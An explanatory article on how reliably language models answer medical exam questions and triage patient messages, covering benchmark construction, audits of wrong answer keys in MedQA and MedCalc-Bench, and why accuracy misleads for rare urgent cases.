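# How reliable are language models that answer or classify medical questions?

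## How do language models answer and sort medical questions, and how are they scored?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because that text includes medical writing, they can answer questions about symptoms, drugs and diagnoses. They can also sort medical text into categories, for instance by marking a patient's message as urgent. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 open medical tests, lists hospital administration, decision support for clinicians and chatbots for patients among the uses explored so far.

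Researchers usually test these models on exam questions. MedQA, for example, is a benchmark in the style of the US licensing exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, which researchers use to compare models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models in September 2026, and the best two answered about 95% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 87% for the expert baseline. How to interpret that figure depends on what the models had to produce and how the researchers scored their output.

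### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The process is the same for any text, so a medical question has to be written as a text that the model can continue. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) gave the model an exam question followed by "among A through D, the answer is", which makes a letter the most likely continuation. In another version, they inserted "Let's think step by step", let the model write out some reasoning, and only then asked for the letter.

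The prompt, which is the text that people give the model, can affect its score considerably. Codex, an older OpenAI model, scored 52.5% on MedQA with a plain prompt. The same model scored 60.2%, just above the pass mark of 60%, when researchers put five solved examples before each question, asked for step-by-step reasoning, ran each question 100 times and took the most common answer. The share of runs that end in the same answer also gives a rough measure of confidence, but it doesn't show whether that confidence matches actual accuracy (calibration).

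Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the very large set of internal numbers that its behaviour depends on. Developers take an existing model and a relatively small set of examples for one task or field, compare the model's output for each example with the answer on record (the label), and adjust the weights to make the label more likely next time. A medically specialised model, such as Google's MedGemma, has had this kind of extra training on medical text or questions. Companies offer general models, such as GPT-5.5, for all purposes.

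Either kind of model can produce three quite different things, and a score on one of them does not transfer automatically to the others.

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list of options, one of which is correct, and can compare them with one another. Warner and colleagues found in early runs that their grader marked correct choices as wrong because of formatting. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a concise answer. The team's final grader accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

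When a question comes without answer options, the model has to write its own answer, which is closer to what a patient or doctor would ask of it. These answers are hard to score. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing but share no words, so older methods that count overlapping words fail, and human graders are expensive. The common solution is to have another language model judge the answer by comparing it with the recorded one. Warner and colleagues used two judge models for almost all of their open-ended tests so that the result would not depend on the bias of one. They also found that some recent judges can use their medical knowledge to correct a poor recorded answer, which helps but means that the judge is no longer simply applying the answer key.

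A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as urgent or not urgent. The people who build the system must choose the categories and supply the labels. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) used real messages from a health system in central Illinois, which physicians had labelled. They compared GPT-4o, a general model, with BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which are specialised in biomedical and clinical text, and tried both fine-tuning and prompts containing a few examples.

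### MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Three benchmarks appear often in this field. Each gives the model a short list of possible answers, but they test rather different abilities.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a set of questions collected from real and mock medical licensing exams that were freely available online. The English part has 12,723 questions from the US exam, of which 1,273 form the test set. The researchers randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. A question averages about 117 words and typically opens with a vignette, a short written patient case. In one example, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days and recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The question asks for the most likely cause, and the options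 are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis. The answer key gives chlamydia. The reader has to know that chlamydia often produces this pattern in the urine, and must ignore the man's diabetes and his mother's arthritis.

The best system in 2020 scored 36.7% on these questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% in 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% in 2023 (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, 2023).

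*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions, and its questions are much shorter, averaging about 13 words. They come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. They cover 21 subjects and mostly test factual knowledge. One, which describes no patient, asks which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica, a condition that causes numbness or burning on the outer thigh. The options are the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh (the correct answer), the sural nerve, the medial cutaneous nerve of the thigh and the femoral nerve. Only the benchmark's maintainers can score answers to the official test questions, so researchers often use the separate validation set, as Liévin and colleagues did with a sample of 1,000.

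*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from research papers whose titles are questions. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. One item reads "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" In the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins (cholesterol drugs) developed this irregular heartbeat after surgery, compared with 33% of the others, and the label is yes. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced Med-PaLM, calls this a closed-domain task because the answer must come from the supplied text, whereas MedQA and MedMCQA are open-domain because the model must rely on its own knowledge.

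Two medical-degree candidates labelled 1,000 items in PubMedQA. Only one of them could read the paper's conclusion. They discussed any differences and dropped items they could not agree on. "Yes" means that the paper's results point to yes, not that the answer is universally true. "Maybe" covers findings that hold only under some conditions, as well as questions about several treatments or diseases that have different answers for each. About 55% of the labels are yes, so a program that always answers yes scores 55.2% on the test set.

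In the same experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT to output a probability for each of the three answers. With only 450 labelled examples, it reached about 57% accuracy, hardly better than always answering yes. It reached 68.1% after they first trained it on about 200,000 questions that a simple program had made from paper titles, and then on more items with machine-made labels.

The human score that counts as "expert level" comes from a different sort of person on each benchmark. The 78% that researchers quote for PubMedQA is the score of the one annotator who answered without seeing the abstract's conclusion. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average mark that Pal and colleagues give for the top candidates in the Indian exams.

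### Scoring a classifier

For exam questions, researchers nearly always report accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label. Accuracy works fairly well when every question counts the same and no answer is much more common than the others, but it works badly for a classifier that looks for something rare.

Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 patient messages, of which 100 are urgent. A classifier flags the ones it rates as urgent. Its sensitivity, the share of urgent messages that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-urgent messages that it does not flag, is 95%.

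| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 urgent messages and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 non-urgent messages, which produces 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure a nurse working through the flagged messages would notice. The classifier's accuracy is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000, or 94.95%. A program that labels every message non-urgent has an accuracy of 99%, but it misses all 100 urgent messages.

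Positive predictive value depends on the classifier and also on how common urgent messages are (their prevalence):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Doctors who write test cases tend to include many emergencies, so a classifier's alarms are more often correct on those cases than in a clinic where emergencies are rare. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) included a set of 41 physician-scripted cases, 27 of them hazardous. On that mix, about 97% of the alarms from the classifier in the worked case would be correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the figure is 15% in the clinic with 100 urgent messages in 10,000.

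The main part of their study resembles the worked case but uses real messages. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, sent these 2,000 texts between January 2023 and November 2025. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any model's output, and found a hazard in 165 of them (8.2%). The general models were not fine-tuned, only prompted to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The table compares two of them with logistic regression, a much older statistical method that here weighs the words in a message, and with an imaginary program that never flags anything. The accuracy column is calculated from the published counts.

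| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 | 32.1% | 86.3% | 17.4% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 | 10 | 1.8% | 99.5% | 23.1% | 91.4% |
| Logistic regression | 160 | 1,665 | 97.0% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 16.5% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | none | 91.8% |

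Gemini was far more accurate than GPT-5.5 even though it missed 162 of the 165 hazards, and the program that flags nothing was more accurate than both. Logistic regression caught nearly every hazard by flagging nearly every message. Its builders could choose that behaviour because the method gives each message a score, and they set the cut-off above which a message counts as hazardous. A lower cut-off catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. The language models in this study returned only a yes or a no, so they had no cut-off to adjust.

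### Three uses, three kinds of risk

Exams are a convenient first test of a language model, but they are not enough on their own. A mistake only loses a mark, no patient depends on the answer, and the exam writer has already gathered the relevant findings, put them in order and made sure that one option is right.

Sorting messages for staff is riskier, since an urgent message that the model misses may sit in a queue. False alarms also take up the time of staff who have little to spare. The messages are also rougher than exam vignettes. Those that Basu and colleagues studied were a few dozen words long, at a fourth- to fifth-grade reading level, and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the physicians' scripted cases. The accuracy required depends on whether a clinician reviews the model's output. For triage with no physician involved, the researchers required sensitivity and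 specificity of at least 80% each, a threshold based on the trial of an autonomous device for detecting diabetic eye disease. No tool or combination of tools met it. Where a clinician reviews every flagged message, they required only high sensitivity, and two set-ups passed. With one of these, staff would have to read 729 of every 1,000 messages, and it would still miss 12 hazards.

When a model advises patients, that second reader is absent. The patient decides which symptoms to mention, interprets the reply alone and acts on it. The most important part of the reply is often the disposition, meaning the recommended course of action, from care at home to calling an ambulance. A model can name a plausible illness and still advise less urgent care than the case needs, an error that clinicians call under-triage. Neither exam accuracy nor ratings of how good an answer looks measure this. Singhal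 and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 1,066 consumer health questions, and the physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. The comparison doesn't show what a worried person would have typed or what that person would have done after reading the answer.

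## How often is the recorded answer wrong?

When a recorded answer is wrong, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for making the same mistake. Several research groups have checked the answer keys of medical benchmarks, especially MedQA. Their estimates of the share of bad items range from 2% to 30%, mostly because they looked at different questions and used different definitions of a bad item.

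### Four kinds of label error

Some recorded answers are wrong. MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to calculate medical scores from patient notes, includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is by adding up points for different responses. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues found in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) that the script used to produce the recorded answers counted one value twice, which made the recorded score too high.

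Other questions lack information the reader needs. One MedQA question asks what is wrong with a 72-year-old woman who is short of breath, and it refers to a graph of the pressure and volume in her heart. The benchmark contains only text, so the graph is missing. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, found this by looking up questions in their original question banks. They also found questions whose text gives no sign that anything is missing. One asks for the mechanism of the burning that a 43-year-old woman has felt behind her breastbone for years. The original included a chest scan showing widespread scarring of the lungs, which points to a disease affecting the whole body. Without the scan, her symptoms could easily be ordinary acid reflux.

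Some questions have more than one defensible answer. In one MedQA question, a 3-month-old girl has a heart murmur and trouble breathing while feeding, and the test-taker must choose what the cause is associated with. The options include a missing piece of chromosome 22, which is the recorded answer, and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The question bank has since added a sentence saying that the baby's muscles spasm when someone takes her blood pressure. That sign makes the recorded answer the only defensible one, but the MedQA version doesn't include it.

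Recorded answers can also go out of date, especially for questions about first-choice treatments. The answer to one MedQA question depends on which drug guidelines recommend first for ringworm of the body. OpenAI's o1 was marked wrong for choosing griseofulvin over itraconazole. Liu and colleagues say the recorded answer is still correct, but a new guideline could make it wrong, and the benchmark's answer would not change. Few outdated answers have been confirmed so far. In an audit described below, Nananukul and Kejriwal put only 3 of 125 suspect questions in this category.

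### Physicians re-mark the whole of MedQA

The most complete check of MedQA is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), by the Google team that built Med-Gemini, a family of models specialised for medicine. The team recruited 18 primary care physicians in the US and collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 test questions.

Each physician first read the question and its four options, chose as many options as seemed right (or none), and said whether the question referred to anything missing, such as a figure or a lab result. The physician saw the recorded answer only after that, and could then revise. The team counted a label error when the physician's final choice still left out the recorded answer, and counted the question as ambiguous when the final choice still included more than one option. Each question took 255 seconds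 on average.

To turn these ratings into a rate, the team repeatedly drew three ratings for each question and counted a fault only if all three agreed. On average over 1,000 rounds, 3.8% of the questions (about 48) lacked information, 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong answer key and 0.7% (about 9) were ambiguous.

The 2.9% estimate may be too low. The physicians' answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some physicians had presumably remembered something, but others may have deferred to the key, and the study's design can't distinguish the two. The unanimity rule is also strict. When the team used a majority vote instead, it discarded up to 20.9% of the questions as uncertain.

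Other features of the design push the estimate up. The raters were generalists judging questions from many specialties. They spent about four minutes on each question, and the team did not ask them to look anything up, so they will sometimes have rejected a correct key. The team also drew each committee's ratings with replacement. This made unanimity easier to reach, because the same physician could be counted two or three times. If two of a question's three raters reject the key, a committee drawn this way has an 8 in 27 chance of rejecting it unanimously.

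Med-Gemini's accuracy rose slightly, from 91.1% to 91.8%, without the questions that the committees unanimously faulted, and to 92.9% without those that a majority faulted. Nearly all of the gain came from removing questions with wrong answer keys. The physicians also agreed less with one another about the keys on questions that Med-Gemini had missed, which suggests that the model's mistakes are more common where the key is doubtful.

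### Working back from a model's misses

Liu and colleagues checked the questions that a model got wrong. In January 2025 they ran o1, a general model, on MedQA. It missed 63 of the 1,273 questions, and they traced each one to its source in the online question banks Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. In 14 cases the original question had a figure that the answer depended on. In 12 more, the bank had since reworded the question to remove an ambiguity. The researchers treated the remaining 37 as real errors by o1.

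Flawed questions accounted for 41% of o1's misses, while Saab and colleagues found fault with 7.4% of the test. These figures are compatible. The 41% is a share of o1's 63 misses, and the same 26 flawed questions are only 2.0% of the whole test. Flawed questions make up a large share of a good model's misses because it gets nearly everything else right. The two groups also used different evidence. Saab and colleagues relied on physicians' opinions, whereas Liu and colleagues counted a question as flawed only if it was missing a figure or the question bank had corrected it, so a wrong answer key that the bank never noticed would count against o1.

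The bigger limitation is that Liu and colleagues only opened the questions that o1 had missed. There are four possibilities for any question:

| | Model gives the recorded answer | Model gives another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer is right | Point awarded, correctly | Point lost, correctly |
| Recorded answer is wrong | Point awarded by mistake | Point lost by mistake |

An audit of only the questions a model missed can't find wrong recorded answers that match the model's, because those questions were scored as correct. The answers may match because the model learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question. MedQA has also been public since 2020, so the model may have seen the question with its recorded answer during training.

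The physicians thought that about 48 questions lacked information, and Liu and colleagues found that 14 of the questions o1 missed lacked a figure. Unless the physicians were badly wrong, o1 gave the recorded answer to most of the incomplete questions, perhaps because the missing information didn't matter, or because it guessed correctly or had memorized the answer.

Dropping the 26 flawed questions raises o1's score from 95.1% to 97.0%. The corrected score is too high, because the calculation removes only flawed questions that o1 got wrong and keeps any that it got right.

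A careful person given the heart question without its graph would probably say that something was missing. Neither o1 nor o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did so on any of the 26 flawed items. The researchers later gave the same items to a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, which reported a missing figure in five and an unresolved ambiguity in one.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a much higher figure in *FindTheFlaws*. They selected 319 MedQA questions, including 255 that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had missed, and asked two clinicians to answer each one without seeing the recorded answer. The clinicians could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, or 30%, neither clinician gave the recorded answer.

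The 30% is not an error rate for MedQA, since four-fifths of the questions were included because GPT-4 had failed them. Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, where practice differs from what a US exam expects. They could also read GPT-4's long answers, which usually argued for an option other than the recorded one and may have swayed them. Partway through, the researchers started telling the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions, and the share on which neither clinician matched the key fell from 37% to 25%. Recchia and colleagues labelled the 97 questions "unreliable" and left open whether the cause was the key, the clinicians or the difference in national practice.

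### Questions that every model misses

Nananukul and Kejriwal compared fourteen models with one another on 3,076 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the US licensing exams. Twelve of the models all missed the same 107 questions, of which 48 were in MedMCQA, 42 in PubMedQA, 12 in MedQA and 5 in MedBullets.

On 94 of the 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. If the questions were just too hard, the models' answers would probably scatter more. One PubMedQA item asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well people manage daily tasks, is enough on its own to judge how stroke patients are doing. The recorded answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no. In some MedMCQA items, typing errors garble the options, and one option begins "All buccal cusp are fo same size".

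Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve doctors would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of web text and can share a mistake. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the 107 questions as worth reviewing rather than as confirmed errors.

They reviewed the keys, but with another language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It judged 612 questions: the 107, another 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. It saw the question, the options and the key, but not which group the question came from or how the models had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then checked all 136 objections and upheld 125.

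| Group | Questions | Suspect | Wrong key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 1 |
| Four best models disagree | 445 | 60 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 2 |
| Answered correctly by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even among the suspect questions, only a minority have a clearly wrong recorded answer. Most are ambiguous or have a second answer that is just as good. On 94 questions, most of the models gave the same answer, and it differed from the recorded one. The objection to the recorded answer held up under review in 59 of these. In the other 35, the reviewers sided with the recorded answer, so the models appear to have made the same mistake.

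The last row is the only direct check for wrong recorded answers that the models agree with. The reviewer found none in 60 questions, which is somewhat reassuring but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448 questions that every model answered correctly. The reviewer was also a language model, so it would miss any misconception that all the models share. A sample of these easy questions checked by physicians would be more convincing.

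Removing all 125 suspect questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and broke a tie between two DeepSeek models, but otherwise left the models' order unchanged. A large change in the order was unlikely because every model had missed 65 of those questions, so only the other 60 could affect the ranking.

### Three questions against 37

The ranking as a whole held up, but not every gap in it is necessarily meaningful. On MedQA's 1,273 questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.66% (1,205 correct) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 94.42% (1,202 correct), a difference of three questions. The physicians in the Med-Gemini study suspected that about 37 recorded answers were wrong, about twelve times that difference.

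Suppose that on one of those 37 questions Qwen gave the recorded answer and DeepSeek gave the one the physicians prefer. Correcting the key would shrink Qwen's lead by two points, because Qwen would lose one and DeepSeek would gain one. Two such questions are enough to put DeepSeek ahead. Even without corrections, the difference is not statistically solid, because the margins of error for the two scores overlap almost completely.

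Wrong answer keys don't change which model is ahead when the gap is large. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, got 859 questions right, 346 fewer than Qwen. Even if all 37 suspect keys were wrong, and every correction took a point from Qwen and gave one to Llama, the gap would shrink by only 74 questions.

The figure of 37 is also somewhat doubtful. If 37 keys were plainly wrong, strong models should miss most of those questions, yet only 12 MedQA questions were missed by all twelve models. The true number of wrong keys could well be above 12, because weaker models sometimes match a wrong key by chance and any model may have seen the key in training. But some of the keys the physicians rejected are probably fine.

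Errors at this level also occur outside medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work that found wrong labels in an average of at least 3.3% of items across ten common machine-learning test sets, and faults in an estimated 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test.

### When models help write the labels

Recorded answers are wrong much more often in MedCalc-Bench, whose labels came partly from language models, than in MedQA, whose answers came from people who write exam questions.

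Each item gives the model a patient note and asks for one of 55 scores or calculations that doctors use, such as bleeding risk. The original builders produced about 11,000 labelled examples by having GPT-3.5 match notes to suitable questions and GPT-4 pull the relevant facts out of each note. Scripts then did the arithmetic. A mistake at any of these stages ended up in the label. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded a value that no living patient could have. In another, the question asks for the sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so there is no sensible answer.

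Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test items in three stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, checked each label and the facts and rules behind it in five separate runs. At least four of the five runs flagged 279 labels (26.6%). A physician reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the model on all seven.

Next, five runs of the same model worked out each answer from only the note and the question, with web search and a calculator, and could answer that the score was impossible to compute. The runs agreed sufficiently on 887 items. Of these, 220 new answers differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 were "impossible to compute", together making up 27.3% of the test set. The researchers call this a minimum because it excludes the 160 items on which the runs did not sufficiently agree. The two estimates are close, but both come from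 Gemini, so a rule that it consistently misreads would distort both.

Three physicians among the paper's authors worked out the answers to 50 items, one physician per item. The new labels matched the physician's answer on 37 items and the original labels on 10. These were the items on which the old and new labels disagreed most, so the original labels are certainly more than 20% accurate overall. The new labels contain errors too, since 13 of them didn't match.

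The original labels make good models look considerably worse than they are. In February 2026 the researchers tested four leading general models on the 887 items. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. The new labels came mostly from a language model, so they could favour answers that other language models tend to give, but the physicians' 50 items point the same way. The benchmark's maintainers have since started to release corrected versions.

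Ye and colleagues also tested how bad labels affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on the same 4,593 examples by reinforcement learning, which here rewards the model when its answer matches the label. One copy learned from the original labels and the other from the new ones, with everything else the same.

Before training, both copies got 28% of the 50 physician-labelled cases right. Late in training, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy trained on the original labels 38.4%. The difference of 13.5 points is about seven answers, and these were the cases where the choice of labels mattered most. On the full 887 items the advantage was 8.7 points, but that test is less independent because the same Gemini process produced most of the labels in both the training set and the test. On a further group of tests that included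 MedQA, the gain was only about one point.

The gain on the physicians' cases is hard to dismiss, though it rests on one training run per set of labels. It is also to be expected if the errors are systematic. Random mistakes push a model in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas a script that always adds up a score wrongly rewards the same wrong method every time.

### Do label errors explain failures with patients?

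Some models that do very well on exams do much worse when patients use them. Errors in the exam keys don't explain this gap, because a wrong key usually lowers a good model's score. Every correction described above raised scores, by 0.7 to 1.8 points for Med-Gemini, by two to three points for the twelve models, and by 16 points or more on MedCalc-Bench. Better exam keys would therefore widen the gap between exams and practice.

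One way label errors could still matter is that they let a benchmark reward guessing. If a question's graph is missing, a model that guesses the recorded answer gets full credit, while a model that points out that the graph is missing gets none. Developers who tune their models to such tests have little reason to teach them to ask for missing information, which a model needs to do when a patient gives an incomplete account. This effect is plausible, but no audit described here tested it.

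The other is training. The Qwen experiment shows that a model can learn wrong methods from wrong labels, and a developer who fine-tunes on a flawed medical dataset could build those errors into a product. It is unclear how often this happens with larger models, and the main harm in the experiment was to the one task the labels covered.

Physicians' labelling errors in the clinical studies could also make a model look unsafe. In Basu and colleagues' study of patients' text messages, GPT-5.5 missed 112 of the 165 messages that physicians had labelled as hazards. If 2.9% of those labels were wrong, as physicians estimated for MedQA, at most five of the misses would be labelling errors. If the error rate were as high as in MedCalc-Bench, and every wrong label fell among the misses, GPT-5.5 would still have missed 67 of the remaining 120 hazards.

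## How do the chosen categories and annotators shape what a model learns?

A label can be correct and still be a poor training target. Suppose a patient writes that she has had a cough on and off for a month and would like to come in. A clinic that sorts messages into urgent and non-urgent would mark hers non-urgent. On a six-level urgency scale, it might be level 4, a visit that isn't time-sensitive. A clinic that sorts by type of work could file it under scheduling or send it to a clinician. None of these labels is wrong, but a model trained on one set of categories doesn't learn the distinctions that another set requires.

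Patients' messages have no official answers, unlike exam questions, so they show the effects of label design well. Like other teams, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) wrote their own urgency scale in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* because they knew of no accepted one outside emergency medicine.

### What the categories mean

With only two categories, a fever that needs a same-day visit and a possible stroke may both be labelled "urgent", so the model cannot learn from the labels which to put first. Extra categories carry more information, but each one adds a boundary on which labellers can disagree.

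Categories can also mix two questions. Gatto and colleagues describe an earlier system that assigned each message to one of five groups: urgent, clinician, prescription refill, schedule or form. "Urgent" concerns how soon someone should act, while the other groups mostly concern who should act. If a patient asks for a refill and mentions new chest tightness in the last line, the message fits both "urgent" and "prescription refill". If the labeller picks "prescription refill", the model learns to ignore the chest tightness.

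Shifa and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling urgency separately and allowing several topics per message, but some of their topics overlap. The physicians used "Question" for short general inquiries, such as "Is this refill available?", although the list also had a category for refills. Another hospital could reasonably file that message under refills.

Fine-tuning on the hospital's 280 labelled messages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 24% to 97.8% on the full classification, and from 90% to 97.5% on urgency alone. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning the hospital's filing habits, since GPT-4o already did fairly well on urgency, the more medical question. Shifa and colleagues give no agreement rate between the physicians and no sensitivity for urgent messages. An accuracy of 97.5% means about seven errors in 280 messages, and all seven could be missed urgent messages.

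When categories have an order, some errors are worse than others. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four categories that each name an action: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. The messages came from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients write to physicians. Zhou and Li trained BioBERT and several older statistical methods on 700 messages and tested models on 300 others. They did not train the general models, but prompted them with up to 12 solved examples.

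The main measure was macro-F1. F1 combines a category's sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages this across categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest at 0.475, and BioBERT was the best of the trained baselines at 0.378, though their margins of error overlap. Apart from the two baselines, the models in the table below are small general models released in 2024 and 2025.

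The test set had 26 emergencies. The counts here follow from the published rates.

| Model | Emergency care (correct) | Clinician review (one level too low) | Appointment or self-care (two or three levels too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, balanced training set | 17 | 2 | 7 |
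| BioBERT | 7 | 11 | 8 |

Logistic regression caught as many emergencies as Claude Haiku, so the two have the same sensitivity, but it sent seven of the emergencies it missed to a routine appointment or left them at home. The general models made no such errors, which is encouraging, but 26 emergencies are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous miss.

Every model did badly on the 24-to-48-hour category, where no leading model's F1 exceeded 0.341. When two models agreed on that label, they were right only about a quarter of the time. This may be partly because the category is defined as symptoms that are potentially serious but "not clearly requiring emergency care", which leaves a lot to the reader's judgment. Many of the researchers' disagreements while writing the guidelines were about the boundaries between this category and its neighbours. Zhou and Li point out that their design can't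 distinguish errors caused by a vague category from those caused by missing information or a weak model.

### Ranking messages instead of sorting them

Gatto and colleagues tried to avoid category boundaries by asking which of two messages is more urgent. They argue that clinics define "urgent" differently and that categories don't rank the messages within them. Their benchmark, PMR-Bench, contains 1,569 messages: 1,121 from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions, 388 from a US hospital, and 60 that the research team wrote to resemble the hospital's.

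A model reads two messages and scores whether the second is more urgent than the first. The researchers swap the messages and run the model again, because models can favour whichever message comes first. The higher of the two scores decides which message is ranked as more urgent. To sort an inbox of 30 messages, they compare all 435 pairs and rank each message by its wins, giving extra weight to clear wins.

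UrgentReward-8B is one of several fine-tuned models of different sizes. With 8 billion parameters (weights), it is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. It learned from triplets of a message, a more urgent one and a less urgent one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of messages | Test pairs | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | After, pairs at least 4 levels apart | After, pairs less than 2 levels apart |
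|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,502 | 66% | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| Written by the team | 435 | 68% | 71% | 91% | 62% |
| Hospital | 566 | 67% | 74% | 92% | 63% |

The gain is large only on Reddit. On the hospital's messages and those written by the team, the model is good at telling an emergency from a trivial complaint, but only somewhat better than chance when the two messages are close in urgency. The order of close pairs is also the least obvious to staff.

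The Reddit and hospital scores probably overstate how well every model performs, because the researchers had a language model check each test pair twice against the clinicians' replies and kept only pairs whose order was clear both times. The 435 pairs written by the team are all the possible pairs in one inbox, so they include pairs that are hard to order. Fine-tuning gained just three points there, although the model also had only 30 messages to learn from.

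Ranking still relied partly on categories. For the Reddit and hospital messages, the researchers assigned each message to one of six urgency levels and then built pairs from the levels. Nurses and physicians compared pairs directly only for the messages the team wrote. They could not declare a tie, and when two patients seemed equally urgent they often used the medical record to choose. Two clinicians both judged 20 of the pairs and agreed on 17, or 85%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63. Twenty pairs are too few to determine how far the model's 71% falls short of a clinician's performance.

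In the fairest comparison of ranking and categories for sorting an inbox, Gatto and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, MedGemma 27B, for each method. They scored the sorted inboxes on a measure that rewards urgent messages near the top and penalises them near the bottom. Ranking did much better on the messages written by the team (0.66 against 0.27), better on those from the hospital (0.75 against 0.66) and about the same on those from Reddit (0.61 against 0.62). Each figure comes from a single inbox of about 30 messages.

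A clinic would also need a cut-off for staff to know when to act on a ranking, since the top message may be trivial some days and the tenth may be an emergency on others. A mild complaint could stay at the bottom as new messages arrive, so the researchers suggest factoring in waiting time.

They also checked for differences by sex in the inbox the team wrote. The fine-tuned MedGemma ordered the pair correctly 75% of the time when the less urgent patient was a woman, but only 60% when the less urgent patient was a man. This could mean that the model rates men's complaints as more urgent than clinicians do. But the published counts imply that only five of the 30 patients were men, so a few unusual messages could explain the difference.

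### Who assigns the label, and what they can see

PMR-Bench sorts patient messages into six levels based on clinicians' replies. If a clinician told a patient to go to the emergency department, a language model (GPT-5 for the Reddit posts) put the message at level 1. Advice on self-treatment meant level 5. This method takes little effort and records what clinicians actually advised, but their replies depend on more than the message. A clinician may offer an appointment the next day because a slot is free as well as out of concern.

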